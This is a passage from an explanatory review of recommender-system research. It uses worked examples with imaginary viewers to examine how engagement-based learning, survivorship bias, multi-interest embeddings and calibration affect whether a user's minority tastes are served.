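The decline in lectures also depends on the compounding, which is one rather crude way to learn. A more careful recommender would divide the number of continuations by the number of times it showed each category, and would get the same two estimates, 0.5 and 0.875, in every round. If it set the shares in proportion to those estimates, lectures would drop to 36 per cent and stay there. If it always showed the category with the higher estimate, lectures would vanish after the first round. The decline in the table is gradual because that recommender doesn't separate what Ruth likes from what it has been showing her. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), a simulation study,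 calls this kind of contamination "algorithmic confounding".

The example makes the favourable assumption that Ruth's tastes stay fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models users whose preferences move towards what they are recommended. The recommender is a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation and has to balance exploration (trying things to learn about them) against exploitation (repeating what has worked). It treats tastes as fixed. Under certain conditions it still learns the population's preferences correctly, but the balance it strikes affects what those preferences become, and a recommender that exploits more can polarise them. If Ruth's tastes behave like this, she may no longer want the lectures after a year of thrillers. The recommendations would then match her tastes, so later logs would not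 show that anything had gone wrong.

*Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that continuously corrects itself towards the preferences a user states on reflection. Its design assumes that the user's behaviour can gradually steer recommendations away from those preferences. The table shows drift in the same direction, but this assumption is not evidence of how fast real feeds drift.

### What slows or reverses the decline

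The formula has no term for aspiration. If a history series is so well made that each lecture leads Ruth to the next with probability 0.95, the same learning rule raises the share of lectures to 60 per cent after five rounds. Aspirational content loses share only when it holds attention for less time than its competitors, which is plausible for demanding material but not inevitable.

Exploration keeps the lecture share from falling to zero. If the recommender fills a fifth of the feed at random, with lectures making up half of those random picks, and fills the rest according to the formula, the lecture share settles at 20 per cent. That is still well below the half that Ruth wants, but she continues to see lectures and the recommender continues to log evidence about them.

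Another remedy is to infer the purpose of each visit. Anwar and colleagues describe a model by Chang and colleagues that estimates a user's hidden intent from past behaviour and context, then uses it to predict what she will do next. If the service knew that Ruth had come for a lecture, it could compare lectures with one another, and their short visits would no longer count against them. But the service has to infer the purpose from behaviour that its front page has influenced. If Ruth opens the app for a lecture, sees eight thrillers and plays one, the log records what looks like an entertainment visit.

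Designers can also change the reward. Suppose Ruth returns the next day after 60 per cent of her lecture visits and 40 per cent of her entertainment visits, and the recommender multiplies the shares by these figures instead. The ratio of lectures to entertainment grows by half in each round, and after five rounds lectures take up 88 per cent of the feed, when Ruth wanted 50 per cent. Rewarding returns reverses the direction of the error, but the effect still compounds, so the feed overshoots the mix she wanted.

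### Separating returning from lingering

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta, makes the most developed theoretical case for using return visits. It argues that users keep returning to a service that is useful to them, whereas moreish content brings them back only for a short while. Because impulse can also bring people back, the method relies on how long the effect of a visit lasts rather than simply counting returns.

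They use a Hawkes process, a model of events in time in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Here the events are Ruth's visits. Her rate of visiting at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over her past visits. The number $a_{t'}$ measures how moreish the visit at time $t'$ was, and $b_{t'}$ measures how useful it was. The effect of moreishness fades at rate $\beta_1$ and the effect of usefulness at the slower rate $\beta_2$.

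In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 4 and $\beta_2$ to 1. With time in days, compare an evening of thrillers ($a = 0.4$, $b = 0.1$) with an evening of lectures ($a = 0.1$, $b = 0.4$):

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after thrillers | Extra visits per day after lectures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
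| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Over all future time, the evening of thrillers and the evening of lectures each directly trigger half a further visit on average, so a recommender that only counted returns would rate them equally. But the thrillers bring Ruth back sooner, while the lectures have more effect from about the eleventh hour on.

The software has to infer $a$ and $b$. It gives Ruth two embeddings, one for moreishness and one for utility, and compares each with the average embedding of the items in a session. It looks for the embeddings, background rate and decay rates that make her recorded visit times most probable, then ranks items by the utility embedding alone.

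Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data from this model, the estimates approach the true values. The proof requires the two decay rates to differ, because otherwise the software can't tell which cause led to a return. The sessions must cover every direction of the embedding space, because data about thrillers doesn't show how lectures would affect the user. What a session contains must not depend on when earlier visits took place, which is hard to ensure in practice because a feed that keeps learning from the log responds to earlier visits. The proof also requires one stretch of time in which the user would see the same items whenever she arrived. This condition is easier to meet, because a feed may not refresh between two visits in quick succession.

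Even when all these conditions hold, the mathematics only yields a fast component and a slow one. Calling the slow one "utility" assumes that users get bored with content that only holds their attention. Agarwal and colleagues expect this, and they cite evidence that utility and long-term retention go together. They explicitly leave out long-term addiction, which could also have a slow component. The label can also miss useful content, such as a video that shows Ruth how to fix a dripping tap so that she doesn't need to come back.

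The tests used simulated users whose visits followed the same model that the software was fitting. As a stand-in for optimising engagement, the team also ranked items by the sum of the two embeddings. This ranking worked well when moreishness and utility pointed the same way. When they opposed each other even slightly, the utility of the items it recommended fell to almost half of the maximum, while the new method stayed at the maximum. The engagement ranking also did badly when few items in the catalogue were useful, and improved as their number rose. Under this model, optimising engagement is therefore less risky for a service with many useful items.

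The amount of data the method needs is a practical problem. In one experiment, the software learned from 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. At ten sessions a day, Ruth would need about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike into a "super user". This would help, but those people may differ in what they wish they watched.

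A company could also use the model for a different purpose, such as maximising the number of daily active users. Agarwal and colleagues warn that one way to do that is to serve moreish content in every session, so that the quickly fading effect never has time to fade. Even a platform that wants to maximise total utility over the years might prefer an item that is useful and moreish to a more useful one that seldom brings anyone back.

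*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) offers an earlier model of return visits that complicates the reading of a low return rate. The rate of visiting rises when the user gets enough utility from what she consumes and falls when she doesn't, but extended consumption also depletes her interest. If Ruth watches lectures every night for three weeks and then stops coming, the lectures may have been excellent and merely too many. (The field studies of podcasts include a deployed recommender that learns from long-term use.)

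### Users who leave drop out of the data

Survivorship bias arises when data come only from those who remained. Engagement data are prone to it because people who find nothing they like stop engaging. In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, Ma (2024) analyzes the effects of this bias on a service that people continually join and leave.

In the model, recommendation quality $q$ is either 3/4 or 1/4, depending on a characteristic of the user that the service can observe. A hidden characteristic $e$, also 3/4 or 1/4, makes some users more loyal than others. In each period a user leaves for good with probability $(1-q)(1-e)$. A loyal user with good recommendations leaves with probability 1/16 and stays for 16 periods on average, while a restless user with poor ones leaves with probability 9/16 and stays for fewer than two. If users with each of the four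 combinations of $q$ and $e$ join in equal numbers, then once arrivals and departures balance, there are nine times as many loyal, well-served users as restless, badly served ones. Well-served users make up half of those who join but three quarters of current users, so a recommender that trains on current users learns mostly from people it already serves well.

Ma's main concern is the A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Suppose a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 for badly served users and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for well-served ones. A test lasting one period would favour the new algorithm, because average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users leaving falls from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. But in the long run, average quality settles at 0.611 and the service has 3.5 per cent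 fewer users than before. The badly served users benefit quickly, while the small loss to loyal, well-served users accumulates over their long stays. In Ma's simulation of this case, the number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so even a fairly patient company could be misled.

Ma writes about differences between people, so extending the argument to tastes within one person is an inference, and only part of it carries over. If Ruth's searches for lectures keep disappointing her, she may start borrowing them from the library while still opening the app for thrillers. She remains an active user, so the company doesn't record a departure, but the visits left in her log are the ones the app already served well. This is survivorship among visits instead of users. The long-run results for the whole service don't transfer so easily, because they depend on a steady supply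 of new users, and there is no similar supply to replace Ruth's lost interest in using the app for lectures. Ma's example also doesn't favour aspirational content, because the change that helped badly served users was the one that did harm in the long run.

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a recommender that is given the types of users that exist, but not which type the current user is. The user likes or dislikes each recommendation, and the first dislike ends the session. The goal is to maximise the number of items the user likes, so in this model a longer session is better.

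In one of their examples, half the users are type 1 and half are type 2. Type 1 users like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. Type 2 users like A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.81. Always recommending A gives an average of 9.55 liked items per session, compared with 4.01 for always recommending B, even though 80 per cent of users like the first item from B. A has the higher average because type 1 users like 19 items in a row on average, which more than makes up for the type 2 users, nearly all of whom leave at once. The policy with the best average therefore serves half the users very poorly.

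The calculation behind this also helps explain what went wrong in Ruth's feed. After a user likes one item from category A, the probability that she is of type 1 rises from 50 to about 90 per cent. Keinan and Ben-Porat get this figure as in the lecture example, by multiplying each type's share by its probability of continuing and then rescaling. The figure is correct in their case because it describes the users who remain. It would also be correct for Ruth within a single visit, but it is a mistake to carry it over to her next visit, when the chance that she wants a lecture is back at one half.

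If the types stand for the purposes of Ruth's visits (again an inference, since the model gives each user one fixed type), the best policy might give her very long thriller sessions and let her lecture visits fail. Adding up likes treats the thriller sessions as compensation for the failed lecture visits. People often accept such trades in their own lives, but Ruth hasn't agreed to this one.

### Popular and niche content

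In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar model a platform that recommends two items at a time, either popular or niche. The platform knows how much users value popular content, but it has to learn from their choices how much they value niche content, which varies between users. When few users love niche content, always recommending popular content maximises engagement.

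Learning from continued engagement can underweight aspirational content because engagement is a poor measure of how much someone values an item. For example, an opera lover might accept a popular film on nine evenings out of ten and get a value of 1 from it each time, but accept an opera every evening and get a value of 5. Switching her to opera raises engagement by only a ninth, while her average value rises from 0.9 to 5. To find her, the platform would have to show opera to many people who don't want it, and it might lose more engagement than it gained.

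With two slots, however, the platform can explore by putting an opera next to a popular film, so that people who dislike opera still have something to watch. If the platform gives enough weight to later rounds, exploring this way keeps engagement close to its maximum and makes users much better off.

Showing Ruth a lecture next to every thriller would sacrifice almost nothing, but it may not reveal her interests the way showing an opera reveals the opera lover's. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* assumes that users always choose the item they value most, and it leaves inconsistent preferences to future work. Under that assumption, the opera lover identifies herself the first time she sees an opera. But when Ruth picks the thriller at nine in the evening, the platform wrongly infers that she isn't interested in lectures.

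### Refusing now for a better feed later

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* comes closer to her situation because it models a conflict within one user, who can also influence what the algorithm learns. Her reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive self determines how long she stays. She can decline to start a thriller, but once she starts, she can't limit the evidence she produces in its favour.

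Refusing a thriller makes tonight worse for Ruth but improves her feed later, so whether she should refuse depends on how much she cares about later evenings. The model represents this with a discount factor $\gamma$, the weight she puts on the next step relative to the current one. Suppose refusing makes tonight worse by 3 and every later evening better by 0.5. The later improvements are together worth $0.5\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to her. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 4.5, so she should refuse. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is 2, so she should watch the thriller, even though the recommender will then send more of them. The break-even point is about 0.86. A user who cares enough about later evenings can therefore correct a recommender that learns from engagement, but she would need the patience that Ruth lacks when choosing what to watch, and she would have to know how the software responds to a refusal.

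## Finding and serving several tastes from interaction logs

Ruth would not have to refuse thrillers to get a better feed if the service could find both of her tastes in the log and make room for each. The two main tools for this are multi-interest models and calibration. A multi-interest model gives each user several embeddings instead of one, so the service can search for items separately for each taste. Calibration adjusts the finished list so that its mix of categories matches the mix in the user's history.

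### Why one embedding can fail

Omar, another imaginary viewer, has more balanced tastes than Ruth. He has watched six thrillers and four lectures. If thrillers sit at (1, 0) and lectures at (0, 1), his average is (0.6, 0.4). A true-crime documentary at (0.7, 0.7) then scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7, while a thriller scores 0.6 and a lecture 0.4. The documentary ranks first, even though Omar has never watched one.

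If he has two embeddings, one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the recommender can score every item against both and keep the higher score. A thriller and a lecture then each score 1, and the documentary stays at 0.7.

A cleverer single embedding wouldn't fix this. Whatever positive numbers $(a, b)$ it contains, a thriller scores $a$, a lecture scores $b$ and the documentary scores $0.7(a+b)$, which is at least 1.4 times the smaller of the two. The documentary therefore always beats either thrillers or lectures. Longer embeddings give training more freedom, since a third number could mark true crime and push the documentary down. But as Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Interest Network with Dynamic Routing for Recommendation at Tmall*, point out, a single embedding would have to be very long to express the range of interests on a large shopping site. (Omar might enjoy the documentary,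 of course. The trouble is that the model ranks it first without any evidence that he would.)

In a real catalogue, the average of several items can be unrelated to any of them. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes the recommender at Pinterest, where people save images called pins. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of three pins, one each about painting, shoes and science fiction, the concept that best described the result was "energy boosting breakfast".

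Kula (2017), in *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests*, adds that giving each user a single embedding can also make the model worse for other users. If most people prefer either horror films or documentaries, the two genres should be far apart in the embedding space. But training has to move them closer together to fit the few users who like both, so the model separates the genres less well for everyone else.

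### Getting several embeddings out of one history

Pinterest's method is the easiest to follow because it clusters each user's history separately. It starts with the pins the user saved or clicked in the past 90 days, each of which already has a fixed embedding. At first every pin is its own cluster. The software then uses Ward's method, from 1963, to repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between items and their cluster centres. It stops when every remaining merger would add more than a set threshold. Omar's six thrillers all sit at the same point, so merging them adds nothing, and the same is true of his four lectures. Merging the thrillers with the lectures would raise the total from 0 to 4.8, so a threshold below 4.8 leaves him with two clusters.

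Pal and colleagues represent each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total squared distance to the others. A medoid is always a pin the user chose, whereas an average can fall on a topic unrelated to any of them. Each cluster's importance score is the sum of its pins' weights, with older pins weighted less. With the setting they preferred, a pin's weight halves about every 69 days. The system then picks up to three medoids at random, favouring those of more important clusters, and fetches the pins nearest to each.

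Li, Liu and colleagues built a neural network called MIND for Tmall, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. It divides the history by "capsule routing", a form of soft clustering in which an item can belong partly to several interests:

1. The network splits each past item between the interests, at first partly at random.
2. It adds up each interest's portions to get that interest's embedding, and shrinks the result to a length below 1.
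3. It compares every item with every interest and shifts more of the item towards the interests it matches.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for three rounds in all.

Suppose that the random start assigns 60 per cent of each thriller to interest A and 60 per cent of each lecture to interest B. Leaving out the matrix that the real network learns for comparing items with interests, Omar's history develops like this:

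| Round | Thrillers assigned to A | Lectures assigned to B | Interest A | Interest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | (0.86, 0.38) | (0.65, 0.65) |
| 2 | 65% | 66% | (0.89, 0.31) | (0.57, 0.72) |
| 3 | 72% | 75% | (0.93, 0.22) | (0.45, 0.80) |

The rounds widen a small random difference between the interests. Without the random start, every item would split evenly and the interests would stay identical. Three rounds aren't quite enough to separate them here, because the documentary still scores 0.88 against interest B, higher than a lecture at 0.80. In the real network, training also adjusts the embeddings and the matrix, which can sharpen the split.

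*Controllable Multi-Interest Framework for Recommendation* (Cen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents ComiRec, a model that can extract interests either by routing or by attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. For attention, training produces a fixed number of scoring rules that all users share. Each rule spreads a total weight of 1 over the user's past items, and the weighted average of those items becomes one interest. For example, a rule that puts 0.15 on each of Omar's thrillers and 0.025 on each lecture gives the interest (0.9, 0.1). Attention takes a single pass instead of the several rounds that routing needs. According to Li and colleagues' survey of multi-interest research, which counted 172 papers by March 2025, attention is now the most common way to extract interests, followed by routing.

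Kula's mixture of tastes gives each taste two embeddings. One scores items, and the other determines how relevant the taste is to a given item. The final score is the average of the tastes' scores, weighted by relevance. This lets the model represent strong dislike. Suppose Omar hates a gory documentary that his thriller taste scores at 0.7 and his lecture taste at −1. Keeping only the higher score would give 0.7 and ignore his dislike. If the lecture taste has 90 per cent of the weight for documentaries, the mixture gives 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.83.

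### How many interests, and whose items reach the list

Ward's method determines the number of clusters from the data. Pal and colleagues say that a light user of Pinterest might have 3 to 5 clusters and a heavy user 75 to 100. MIND instead sets the number of interests by a rule of thumb, the base-2 logarithm of the number of items in the user's history, up to a maximum, so 8 items allow three interests and 32 allow five. Most other models use the same number for everyone. Li and colleagues consider this impractical, and their survey lists adapting the number to each user among the field's open problems.

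The number of embeddings is a poor measure of how many tastes a person has in the everyday sense, because a network set to find three interests will usually find three. Li, Liu and colleagues show how the network divided the histories of two Tmall users. One had looked at headphones, snacks, handbags and clothes, and the network produced an interest for each. The other had looked only at clothes, so the network produced separate interests for sweaters, overcoats and down jackets.

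Finally, the service has to merge the items it found for each interest into one list. Li and colleagues report that a common method, used in Omar's example, is to score each item against every interest and keep the highest score. *MIMA* (2026) argues that this method has a weakness because existing multi-interest models leave the scores from different interests incomparable.

The routing version of ComiRec, for example, shrinks a vector of length $n$ to length $n^2/(1+n^2)$, so an interest built from more items gets a longer embedding. If we again ignore the learned matrix and assume that routing separated Ruth's twenty thrillers cleanly from her two lectures, the thriller interest would have length 400/401, or 0.998, and the lecture interest would have length 4/5, or 0.8. Every thriller would outscore every lecture, so Ruth would get a page of thrillers even though the model had found her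 taste for lectures.

Cen and colleagues counter this with an adjustable bonus for diversity. The software fills the list one place at a time, raising an item's score slightly for each item already on the list from another category. With a bonus of 0.05, Ruth's first four items are thrillers and the fifth is a lecture, and her first ten include seven thrillers and three lectures. She might like this mix, but its proportions depend on a setting that an engineer chose.

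Pinterest gives each sampled cluster the same number of candidates, so a small interest gets as many as a large one if it is sampled. But a heavy user's small interests are seldom sampled. A cluster with 1 per cent of the total importance will be among the three sampled only about 3 per cent of the time.

### When the interests collapse into one

A multi-interest model is trained to predict the user's next item, and that objective doesn't require its embeddings to differ. Two of ComiRec's scoring rules could both produce (0.9, 0.1) for Omar, which would tell the system no more than one embedding while taking twice the computation. Researchers call this interest collapse.

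The usual remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises similarity between interests. Li and colleagues describe a version in which the penalty is the average cosine similarity between interests, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Omar's interests have a similarity of 0.68 after three rounds of routing, so the penalty would push them further apart. Other versions penalise interests that draw on the same items.

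A penalty strong enough to keep a user's embeddings from collapsing into one can also split a single taste. If someone watches only Scandinavian thrillers, pushing her embeddings apart just exaggerates small differences among the thrillers.

*GemiRec* (2025) instead uses interest quantization, in which the model selects a user's interests as separate entries from a numbered set. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) describes similar earlier models, which use attention to decide which of a set of prototypes apply to a user. *GemiRec* found relatively severe collapse in ComiRec and the best separation in its own model, although by a measure it introduced itself. *MIMA* objects that existing methods address collapse only by adding to the main training objective, and proposes assigning each item to only one interest instead.

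### Measured gains

The early comparisons are among the most informative because they show how much of the improvement came from the extra embeddings, even though later models have scored higher.

Kula compared models that differed only in whether they represented each user with one taste or several. Each model predicted the last item in a user's sequence from the items before it. He scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct item's position in the model's ranking.

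| Dataset | One taste | Several tastes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.091 | 0.100 | 10% |
| Goodbooks (books) | 0.116 | 0.136 | 17% |
| Amazon (books, music, videos) | 0.150 | 0.189 | 26% |

Kula had predicted the largest gains where users choose from unrelated categories, and the Amazon results fit that prediction. But adding tastes didn't always help, and on MovieLens the version with two tastes did slightly worse than the version with one. In a simpler type of model that ignores the order of items, one way of adding tastes raised the Amazon score by 69 per cent, while another lowered it by 30 per cent. Kula attributes the drop to difficulty in fitting the model.

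Li, Liu and colleagues tested MIND against YouTube's single-embedding network on ten days of clicks by two million Tmall users. They measured how often the item a user went on to choose was among the model's top 50. YouTube's network scored 12.6 per cent and MIND with five interests scored 20.8 per cent, an improvement of 66 per cent. But MIND with one interest scored 15.1 per cent, so only part of the improvement came from modelling several interests. Going from one interest to five raised the score by 38 per cent on Tmall, but by only 13 per cent on a dataset of Amazon book reviews.

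During training, MIND normally matches each item mainly to the interest closest to it. In a second test, it used the plain average of the interests instead, and accuracy fell sharply.

Tests on old logs favour items people had already found some other way, so live tests matter more. For one week, Li, Liu and colleagues used MIND to serve part of the traffic on Tmall's home page. Its click rate rose as they increased the number of interests per user from one to five, then levelled off. With five to seven interests, it beat both YouTube's network and the older collaborative filter that handled most of the traffic. Adjusting the number of interests to the length of a user's history didn't raise clicks further, but it reduced the cost of running the system.

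In a live experiment at Pinterest, Pal and colleagues randomly assigned users to recommendations from either several clusters or a single embedding, which was an average of past pins that gave recent ones more weight. Both groups saw the same number of recommendations. Saves and clicks were 4 per cent higher with clusters on the main feed and 20 per cent higher for shopping recommendations.

The gain on old logs had been far larger. In that test, each method fetched up to 400 pins, and the researchers counted how many of the pins a user later saved or clicked were very similar to a fetched one. Using three clusters scored about 64 per cent higher than using the weighted average. Most of that advantage evidently didn't turn into extra clicks on the main feed. One likely reason is that people click on something either way. If Omar's page lacks lectures, he picks a thriller instead, and his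 total clicks hardly change.

For the same reason, a 4 per cent rise in clicks doesn't reveal whether minor tastes got better service. Pal and colleagues report total engagement, not how the extra clicks divide among a user's interests or whether users were happier with their choices. (Whether better prediction even proves that people have distinct tastes is a separate question about what logs can establish.)

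### Calibration, or keeping a minor taste on the list

A recommender may identify all of a user's tastes and still serve only the largest. In 2018, Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, illustrated this with a hypothetical user who watches romance films 70 per cent of the time and action films 30 per cent. The most accurate list for this user contains only romance. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) takes up the same example.

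Suppose Omar wants a thriller on 60 per cent of evenings and a lecture on the other 40 per cent. A list of ten thrillers contains 6 suitable items on average (0.6 × 10), while a list of six thrillers and four lectures contains 5.2 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4). A service that maximises the average number of suitable items will therefore drop lectures, even though they make up 40 per cent of his viewing. But the all-thriller list has nothing he wants on four evenings out of ten, while the mixed list always has something.

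*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* attributes the problem to counting suitable items when a viewer can watch only one. Suppose that the quality of programmes of the kind Omar wants that evening follows an exponential distribution (many ordinary ones and a few excellent ones), and that he picks the best. The first thriller on the list then adds 0.6 to the expected value of his evening, the second adds 0.6/2, the third 0.6/3 and so on, because each new thriller is less likely to beat those already there. Lectures add 0.4, 0.4/2, 0.4/3 and so on. The ten largest contributions come from six thrillers and four lectures, which together add 2.30, compared with 1.76 for ten thrillers. In this example, the proportional list is also the best one. The best mix would differ with a different distribution of quality, so the result supports including lectures more strongly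 than it supports the exact ratio.

Steck's own remedy was to make the proportions a goal in themselves. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) sets out the problem formally. Let $p_g$ be the share of category $g$ in the user's history and $q_g$ its share of the recommended list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_g p_g \log \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

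which is zero when the two mixes are the same and grows without limit as the list squeezes out a category that the user has watched. The service then looks for the list with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{average predicted relevance} \;-\; \lambda \times \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the proportions count. If thrillers have a predicted relevance of 0.6 for Omar and lectures 0.4, his list of ten changes with $\lambda$ as follows:

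| $\lambda$ | Thrillers | Lectures | Average relevance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.52 | 0 |

In practice, programmers add a tiny amount to every category to keep the divergence from becoming infinite. Even a small weight on the proportions brings the lectures back, because the divergence rises steeply as a category's share nears zero.

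Checking every possible list would take far too long with a large catalogue. Zhao, Zhu and Caverlee (2021), in *Rabbit Holes and Taste Distortion*, describe the usual shortcut, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever item improves the total most. The shortcut works on the output of any existing recommender, so a company doesn't have to retrain its models. Spotify Research's *Users' Interests are Multi-Faceted* (2023) instead treats the task as a minimum-cost flow through a network. Its example is a listener who likes a lot of pop, some jazz and a few podcasts, and who may otherwise get only pop.

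*Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have found ways to set the weight for each user from that user's own preferences. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) reports that most studies still use Steck's measure of divergence, though some results suggest that other measures may work better.

### Tastes that shift

Calibration matches recommendations to a user's past tastes, which may have changed since. Zhao and colleagues sorted each user's history in three film datasets by time and compared the genres in the first 60 per cent with those in the last 20 per cent. The two mixes differed widely. Lists calibrated to the earlier mix matched it fairly well but poorly matched what the user watched later. Zhao and colleagues call this taste distortion.

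A user's most recent group of films predicted the genre mix of the next group less well than her whole history did. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next group's mix from a sequence of earlier groups, each of four or eight films. Its predictions were over 30 per cent closer to the true mix than the whole history was. Calibrating to the predicted mix, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, raised the share of a user's next films that appeared in the top ten recommendations by 10.5 per cent over a standard recommender, and by 4.3 per cent over a stronger one that already used the order of viewing. Calibration therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, provided the target mix is good.

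It is harder to tell how much of this is a change in taste, because small samples differ by chance. If a viewer had a steady 60/40 taste between two genres, about one in six groups of four films would still be all one genre. One of the datasets averages only about 14 films per user, so the last fifth of a typical history is about three films.

The other two datasets come from MovieLens. Findings by Fan and colleagues suggest that users there often don't rate films in the order they watched them. The neural network's predictions outperformed the whole history by more than chance alone can explain, but the order in which the site displayed films could explain the difference. *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024), which tests calibration against changing preferences on two datasets from different fields, describes its work as preliminary.

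### What calibration does with a skewed log

Calibration has a more basic limit for somebody like Ruth, whose few lectures keep the target for lectures low. In *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (2022), the target comes from the user's past items, each weighted by its rating or another measure. Ruth's twenty thrillers and two lectures give a target of 9 per cent lectures. If the service used ratings and she gave lectures five stars and thrillers three, the target would rise to 10/70, or 14 per cent. That helps, but a list of ten would still have only one or two lectures.

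The distortion can also be invisible to an engineer who has only the log. In the earlier example, lectures were the purpose of half of Ruth's visits but made up only 20 per cent of the log. A list with 20 per cent lectures therefore has a divergence of zero when measured against the log. Measured against the half-and-half mix of her visits, its divergence is 0.22, about twice that of Omar's list of eight thrillers and two lectures.

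A recommender that copies the log also shapes the next log. Engineers at Instagram, in a post published by Meta, illustrate this with an urn that holds one red marble for action films and one grey marble for comedies. A user draws a marble at random, watches a film of that genre, then puts the marble back with another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of red settles at a random level, with every level from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. One colour ends up with more than 90 per cent in only a fifth of cases, so the engineers overstate the effect when they write that one colour eventually dominates. But the early draws have a lasting influence, and a user who began with no preference can end up with a log that shows a strong one.

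A recommender calibrated to its own growing log behaves like this urn if the user picks at random from what it offers. On average, each genre's share stays where it started. Calibration can then stop the recommender from exaggerating a user's main taste, but it does not tend to correct an imbalance already in the log. If Ruth's log starts at 9 per cent lectures, it will stay there on average. If she picks thrillers more often than their share of the list, the share of lectures will decline.

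The Instagram engineers suggest keeping separate queues for long-term and short-term interests, or occasionally showing something close to what the user likes but slightly outside their usual interests. They also use surveys and diary studies to find out how much repetition people will tolerate.

The target in the calibration formula doesn't have to come from the log. *Calibrated Recommendations* mentions a system that combines the user's history with a target set by experts in the field. The service could also use a mix that Ruth chose herself, perhaps through a written taste profile that lets users steer their recommendations. If she asked for 30 per cent lectures, the formula with a high enough $\lambda$ would put three lectures in every list of ten, whether or not she watched them.

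## What interaction logs cannot settle

Multi-interest models usually predict a person's next choice better than models with one embedding per user, but this doesn't prove that people have several tastes. A model with more embeddings is also bigger, and it might predict better for that reason alone. Logs also leave open whether a long session did the user any good, whether one person or two made the choices, and whether the user rejected an item or never saw it.

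### Several tastes or a bigger model

*Diversity Regularized Interests Modeling for Recommender Systems* (2021) draws the usual conclusion that modelling several interests captures users' diverse interests and improves accuracy. On Amazon book data, YouTube's single-embedding network had the right item in its top 50 in 47 per cent of cases, MIND in 58 per cent, ComiRec in 79 per cent and the paper's own best version in 81 per cent. But MIND and ComiRec both use several embeddings, and the gap between them is about twice as large as the gap between YouTube's network and MIND. Other design details evidently matter a great deal. They also differ between YouTube's network and its rivals, so they may explain some of its lower accuracy.

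Size is the most obvious difference to control for when comparing models that have one embedding per user with models that have several. Suppose a service stores embeddings of 64 numbers for a million users and 100,000 items, about 70 million numbers in all. With four embeddings per user, the total rises to 262 million. For a fair comparison, the single-embedding model should be equally large, with about 238 numbers per user and per item. (Many models calculate a user's embeddings from her history instead of storing them. For those, the networks that calculate the embeddings should be the same size.) *Hierarchical Multi-Interest Co-Network For Coarse-Grained Ranking* (2022) gives all the multi-vector models the same number of vectors "for fairness", but makes no similar adjustment for the single-embedding models it compares them with.

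Extra embeddings can improve predictions even when they aren't meant to represent tastes. *On the Embedding Collapse when Scaling up Recommendation Models* (2023) adds sets of embeddings to a model to make it larger. Adding sets gave small but steady improvements in predictions, while enlarging a single set didn't help. According to the paper, the sets must interact non-linearly, because adding the scores from two short embeddings gives the same total as one long embedding containing the same numbers. Multi-interest models avoid this by taking the highest score instead of the sum.

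Matching the models' sizes is necessary but not enough to show that users have several tastes. *Revisiting scalable sequential recommendation with Multi-Embedding Approach and Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that a single embedding did worse than several with the same total length, and it attributes this to *items* having many facets. A multi-interest model could therefore outperform a single-interest model of the same size because films have many facets, even if each viewer has only one taste.

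A convincing test would also hide whole later sessions rather than single items, because a model given the rest of a session can predict a missing thriller from the thrillers on either side of it. The groups should also be stable. Models fitted separately to Omar's odd and even weeks should both separate thrillers from lectures, and restarting the training from different random numbers shouldn't change that.

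Checking which users benefit would also help. *Can One Embedding Fit All?* (2024) proposes several embeddings per user to improve recommendations for people with diverse interests. If people who watch only thrillers gained as much from the extra embeddings as Omar does, the model's size would more likely explain the improvement.

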